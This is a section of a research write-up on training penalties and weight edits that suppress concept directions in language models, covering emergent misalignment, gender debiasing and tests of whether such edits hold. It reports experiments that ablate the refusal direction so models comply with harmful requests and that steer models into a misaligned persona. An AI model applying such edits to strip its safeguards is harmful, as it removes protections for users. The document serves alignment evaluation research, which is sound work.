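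Projecting out the direction is well supported as a way to prevent broad misalignment in LoRA training on insecure code. It also prevents broad misalignment when the training data is openly bad advice, but Nadaf's model learned none of the advice, and nobody measured what else it failed to learn. These experiments do not support subtracting the direction during training.

A loss penalty is a better choice when training is short and the model must learn something close to the behaviour the developer wants to prevent. It also suits a developer who wants to preserve an existing tendency, such as refusing harmful requests, whereas these edits have a different aim. If there is no trustworthy direction, a KL penalty is reasonable for tasks the original model already approaches in roughly the right way.

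Developers need to compare all of these methods with adding a small amount of well-chosen harmless data, which prevented nearly as much misalignment as preventative steering and did not block the narrow task. If the method is an edit, they also need to test the model with the edit switched off, because any compensation in the weights shows up in its answers only then.

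## Testing whether behaviour changed or only the geometry

A developer can first measure the penalised model's behaviour on new prompts and compare the model with one penalised along a random direction. These tests come first because they show whether the penalty did anything useful. The developer can then, roughly in this order, extract the concept direction again, steer the model to see how easily the behaviour returns, train for longer, and fine-tune on unrelated data. These later tests help to explain the result and predict whether it will last.

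Training against a fixed activation reading can change the reading without changing the behaviour, so a low penalty value can't replace any of these tests. The developer needs at least three models trained on the same data from the same starting point: one with the penalty, one with λ = 0, and one with the penalty on a random direction. Several runs of each are better, because results vary by chance from run to run.

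### A penalty against gender bias

The oldest evidence comes from attempts to remove gender bias. In *Debiasing Pre-trained Contextualised Embeddings*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) fine-tuned BERT and four similar models to reduce the gender information in their hidden states for stereotyped words such as "nurse". Developers mostly use these small, older models to turn text into vectors for a classifier.

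At each layer, they average the hidden states of a gendered word such as "she" over many sentences to get a vector v, and repeat this for a long list of feminine and masculine words. The loss has two parts:

gender loss = sum of (v · h)², over all gendered words and all hidden states h of stereotyped words

preservation loss = sum of ‖h − h₀‖², over all hidden states in sentences that contain a gendered word

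total loss = 0.2 × gender loss + 0.8 × preservation loss

Here h₀ is the hidden state in the original model. There is no cross-entropy term, so only the preservation loss keeps the model useful.

The gender loss is zero when the hidden states for "nurse" are perpendicular to the vector of every gendered word. Reaching zero takes more than removing gender, because the vectors for "he" and "she" also have a lot in common. Suppose these vectors are (1, 5) and (−1, 5), where the first coordinate is gender and the second is what the two pronouns share. A stereotyped word at (1, 2) has a loss of 11² + 9² = 202. Removing its gender moves it to (0, 2) and lowers the loss only to 200. Removing the shared part instead moves it to (1, 0) and lowers the loss to 2, even though the gender remains. A penalty on the difference between the two vectors would avoid this problem.

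Kaneko and Bollegala measured bias with SEAT, a test of whether hidden states associate men with careers, mathematics and science, and women with family and the arts. A score of 0 means no association. The last column of the table is an average over five language tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. For the "random words" rows, Kaneko and Bollegala drew the words for both roles in the gender loss at random from the combined lists.

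| Model | Career/family | Maths/arts | Science/arts | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 75.8 |
| BERT, gender penalty | 0.68 | −0.09 | 0.60 | 74.9 |
| BERT, random words | 1.16 | −0.08 | −0.29 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa, original | 1.21 | 1.34 | 1.01 | 80.6 |
| RoBERTa, gender penalty | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 68.7 |
| RoBERTa, random words | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 66.5 |

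BERT kept nearly all of its ability, but both associations that were statistically significant before the penalty remained so afterwards. RoBERTa's bias scores fell much further, but it lost 12 points on the tasks. SEAT is also computed from hidden states rather than behaviour, and Kaneko and Bollegala acknowledge that it can reveal bias but can't rule it out.

### Behaviour, coherence and task scores

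The behaviour test should use prompts that weren't used to choose the direction, the layers or λ. If the unwanted behaviour becomes rarer while coherence and task scores hold steady, the penalty has probably changed what the model does on prompts of that kind. If all three fall, as they might in a model damaged like RoBERTa, the developer can't tell a specific effect from general damage. If the behaviour is as common as before, the penalty has failed, even if its value is low.

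Coherence needs its own column in the results because a model can look safer just by becoming incoherent. Nadaf counted an answer as misaligned only if a judge model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. When Nadaf steered the original model towards the reckless persona, the measured misalignment rate rose to 45.4% and then fell at the next dose, even though 87% of the answers that were still coherent at that dose were misaligned.

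A general benchmark can also miss damage to abilities close to the target. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish preserving fluency and unrelated abilities from preserving behaviours related to the target. For a dishonesty penalty, a related ability might be writing a convincing liar in a story. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* gives a reason to examine the outputs directly. In that study of social bias, steering fine-tuned models mostly suppressed answers unrelated to the stereotype. This was not visible in the overall scores.

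Different behaviour tests can give opposite results. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, applied the 2021 loss and two other debiasing methods to seven models. They measured whether each model gave higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. They also measured bias in applications after further training, for example whether a model predicted people's occupations from their biographies equally well for men and women. With the 2021 loss, one version of BERT became less biased on all three probability measures and more biased on all three application measures.

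Across the 28 original and debiased models, only two of the nine correlations between the two kinds of measure were statistically significant before task training, and only one was afterwards. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) had already compared bias in word embeddings with bias in applications across hundreds of models and found no reliable correlation. The probability measures are computed from a model's outputs, so testing outputs instead of hidden states isn't enough, and the test also has to resemble the use the developer is worried about.

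### The random-direction control

If the penalty on the concept direction changes the behaviour but the same penalty on a random direction doesn't, the choice of direction mattered. If both change it, the penalty may be restraining training in general or damaging the model.

Kaneko and Bollegala compared their gender penalty with a control that used random words. They gave BERT pairs of sentences such as "The accountant ate a bagel" and "The woman ate a bagel", where the first neither implies nor contradicts the second. The gender penalty raised the average probability BERT gave to the correct answer, "neutral", from 82.3% to 87.8%. The control raised it to 85.8%, nearly two-thirds of the improvement. Without the control, the whole gain would have looked like the removal of gender bias. The control may be slightly too strong, though, because the combined lists that supplied the random words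 include the gendered words, so some of the random pairs would have been the real ones.

The controls for BLOCK-EM and Nadaf's projection use random directions, which can have the opposite fault. In thousands of dimensions, a penalty on a random direction may have almost nothing to remove. A fairer control would be a direction for an unrelated property that varies about as much as the concept, such as the topic of the text. The developer can then set λ so that both penalties raise the cross-entropy loss by the same amount.

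### Extracting the direction again

After training, the developer repeats the original extraction on the new model with the same kinds of text. They record whether the new direction separates held-out texts, how close it is to the old one, and whether steering with it changes the behaviour. If steering works but the new direction differs from the old one, this suggests that the model has rerouted the concept. If the developer finds no direction, the concept may be gone, or it may have taken a form that a difference in means can't detect, so it is worth training a classifier on the full hidden states too.

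The classic example comes from research on gender bias in static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every context. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two sets of embeddings that other researchers had debiased. One method set the projection of neutral words on a gender direction to zero. The other trained new embeddings with a loss that gathered gender information into a single coordinate, which users could then drop. Both methods greatly reduced bias, measured using the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she".

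Gonen and Goldberg took the words that had leaned most towards either gender before debiasing, trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of them, and tested it on 4,000 others. After the first debiasing method, the classifier recovered the original leaning of 89% of the test words, compared with 98% before debiasing. After the second method, it recovered 97%, compared with 99%. They also sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using labels, and the clusters matched the words' original leaning 92.5% of the time after the first method and 85.6% after the second.

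Debiasing changes one direction out of hundreds and leaves most similarities between words intact. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

Some of what the classifier recovers is ordinary meaning, since the most biased words include "breastfeeding" and "training camp", which any useful embedding would keep apart. But a program that screens job applications could exploit the same information, and there is evidence that systems that use embeddings do. *Second Order WinoBias (SoWinoBias) Test Set for Latent Gender Bias Detection* (2021) includes embeddings from a method that repeatedly removes the gender information a linear classifier can find. A nonlinear classifier still reached 75% accuracy,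 where guessing would give 50%, and removing the linear information was not enough to stop gender bias when a system worked out whom a pronoun referred to.

The finding carries over only partly to contextual models, whose vectors depend on the sentence. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, ran the same tests on ELMo, an early contextual model, where the classifier reached 86% but clustering only 70%. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) found that a linear classifier could separate gender in a Dutch BERT model and that the information was spread over more than one dimension. Removing a single direction would therefore probably leave some of it behind. Neither study debiased its model before testing it.

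Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, debiased BERT with a different training objective from Kaneko and Bollegala's, then trained a classifier on each layer to predict gender. Accuracy still tended to be high. They suspect this is partly because a classifier with so many dimensions can separate almost any two groups. A run with shuffled labels would test that explanation. Gender would therefore probably remain recoverable after a penalty like Kaneko and Bollegala's, but this is not established.

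If a concept can still be recovered from the hidden states, later layers or later training could use it. But recovering it doesn't prove that the penalty failed, because a model can hold information it doesn't use.

### Steering the behaviour back

The developer tests how close the model is to misbehaving by adding the concept direction to its hidden states in increasing amounts and recording when the behaviour returns. Nadaf ran this test on a model edited by projecting the persona subspace out of weight matrices that write to the residual stream, with no penalty or further training.

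Nadaf measured the effect as a margin, the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones, over 75 prompts. The behaviour returned at a dose of 0.15, the same as without the edit, and the margin rose 1.21 times as steeply. If the edit had removed the behaviour, bringing it back should have taken a larger dose, and the margin should then have risen more slowly. A matched random control never brought the behaviour back. When Nadaf extracted the subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace the edit was supposed to have cleared.

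The model had no training in which to rebuild the subspace after the edit, so although Nadaf describes it as having re-formed, the edit probably left other routes into it open from the start. Nadaf gives a similar explanation, that the edited weight directions overlapped with the ones that carry misalignment about as much as would be expected by chance. The experiment shows clearly how to catch a failed edit, but it gives little evidence about whether a penalty would fail in the same way.

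The developer should compare the penalised model's dose with the original model's, as well as with that of the λ = 0 model. Nadaf could make the original, well-behaved model misaligned by steering it with the same subspace, so a model can respond to the direction without ever misbehaving unaided. If the penalised model needs a smaller dose to misbehave than the original does, it is closer to misbehaving than its answers suggest. If it needs about the same dose, the later layers still respond to the direction as they did in the original, which isn't evidence against the penalty. If it needs a larger dose, training has probably weakened the response.

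When the behaviour persists despite the penalty, projecting out the old direction while the model runs is more useful. If the behaviour then falls, it still depends on the old direction on the test prompts, even though the penalty was low on the training texts. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model is probably producing it another way. The behaviour can also fall only partly. In a model that had already become misaligned, projecting out the persona subspace removed 36% of the misalignment, and projecting out a random subspace removed none.

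Repeating the behaviour test with prompts that invite the behaviour is also worthwhile. Nadaf's edited model crossed the misalignment threshold again when given such a prompt, though Nadaf tried this at only one dose.

### Longer training and later fine-tuning

The next test is to continue the same training, with the penalty still on, for several times as long as planned. If the behaviour returns while the penalty stays low, as it did in BLOCK-EM, the penalty delays the behaviour and the developer has to stop training early. If the behaviour doesn't return, the result is more trustworthy, but only for that length of training.

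Later fine-tuning is a harder test because the penalty is gone. Kaneko and colleagues tracked two debiased models through 5,500 steps of training on ordinary tasks. Bias rose on every task in both the debiased models and the originals, and in some cases the debiased model was more biased from early on. Jin and colleagues reported in 2021 that debiasing survives fine-tuning, but Kaneko and colleagues point out that Jin's group tested one model on two datasets. *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness* (2024) also finds that debiased models relearn bias, and attributes this to forgetting.

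In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on five newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They edited the weights to remove or weaken the refusal direction, which made the models comply with harmful requests. They then trained all the weights for 1,024 steps on general instruction data in which about 0.1% of the answers were refusals. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning with a reward model that gave low scores to harmful answers.

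| Model | Refusals, original | After the edit | After instruction training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 3% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 14% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | 10% |

Instruction training undid 69% of the edit's effect on average, and reinforcement learning only 2%. The two experiments used different data and settings, so this doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself undoes less of an edit. A second edit, which made answers shorter, survived instruction training better. Its effect remained in full in the Llama models but disappeared in SOLAR. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, which contained some refusals but little that contradicted short answers. They did not vary the share of refusals to test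 this.

The weights did not show that the refusals had come back. Across all 20 runs, fine-tuning reversed at most 0.79% of the edit, and the amount of the direction restored in the weights did not correlate significantly with the amount of behaviour restored. Glass and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning restored refusal without restoring the old direction. This seems likely, but they measured weights, not hidden states on harmful requests. A tiny weight change could still matter if its effect were concentrated on those requests. They also did not steer the models again after training, which would have shown whether the old direction still controlled refusal.

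This was also an edit, so the effect of a penalty might not last exactly as long. The fine-tuning data should contain a little of the behaviour in question, because data with none of it would not test whether the result lasts.

### Training on geometry alone

Training on hidden states can change behaviour, though the evidence so far could suggest otherwise. In the best example, *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B to do arithmetic with months, such as finding the month four months after June, using a loss on its hidden states and no loss on its answers.

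The model represents numbers partly as positions on circles. The numbers 3, 13 and 23, for example, share a position on a circle with period 10. These positions are blurred in the original model. Todd and colleagues trained a small LoRA adapter at layer 4 with a loss at layer 18. The loss pulled the average hidden state for each starting month, and for each number of months to add, towards its ideal position on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. They trained on questions where the two numbers added up to at most 24, and tested up to 96.

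| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% |
| Trained on answers | 71.9% |
| Trained on geometry | 73.3% |
| Trained on geometry, in a random subspace | 28.4% |
| Trained on geometry, with shuffled target positions | 10.2% |
| Original, with the trained model's circle positions copied in | 37.3% |

The two main results use the best-scoring settings. When Todd and colleagues chose the settings on a separate set of questions, both methods reached 62.8%. Either way, training on geometry alone matched training on answers. The random and shuffled controls show that both the right subspace and the right targets were necessary.

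In the last row, copying the improved circle positions into the original model did almost nothing. Copying the 16 directions along which the original and trained models differed most recovered 91–94% of the trained model's accuracy. So the loss did change the behaviour, but mostly through parts of the hidden state that the loss didn't measure.

A second task, breaking lines of text at a consistent width, shows the same gap between geometry and performance. Todd and colleagues trained the model's internal count of characters towards an ideal helix, which reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Training on the output reduced it to 4.6, even though the helix explained only 73% of the variation in that model's character counts, compared with 93% in the geometry-trained model's.

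Todd and colleagues sharpened a structure that the model already used to get answers right, and nothing in training opposed the change. With a penalty on a misalignment direction, cross-entropy usually does oppose it. Their result therefore shows that a loss on hidden states can be enough to change behaviour, but not that a penalty can suppress a behaviour that the training data keep reinforcing. Ackerman's honesty tuning is closer to Todd and colleagues' work, since it also pulled hidden states towards a target.

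### Reading the results together

In the table below, a penalty is "low" if it is clearly below the value the same formula gives for the λ = 0 model. We compare with that model because base-anchored penalties start at zero, so they can't be judged by whether they fell during training. "Behaviour changed" means that the unwanted behaviour became rarer without a loss of coherence, and that the random control had no similar effect. A direction "re-forms" if repeating the extraction gives a direction that separates held-out texts and steers the behaviour.

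| Penalty low? | Behaviour changed? | Direction re-forms? | What the developer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | The penalty changed the behaviour on the prompts tested. Longer training could still bring it back. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, in the old place | The behaviour changed, but the concept is still available to later layers. Prompts that invite the behaviour are the next test. |
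| Yes | Yes | Yes, in a new place | The behaviour changed, but the model has another route to it, so a return is more likely. |
| Yes | No | No | The direction never controlled the behaviour, or the model now produces it in a form the extraction can't find. |
| Yes | No | Yes, in the old place | The penalty worked on the training texts but did not carry over to the test prompts. |
| Yes | No | Yes, in a new place | The model has probably rerouted the behaviour. |
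| No | Yes | Either | Training changed the behaviour without reducing the penalised quantity, so the intended explanation is wrong or incomplete. |
| No | No | Either | The penalty was too weak, or conflicted too much with the task, to test the idea. |
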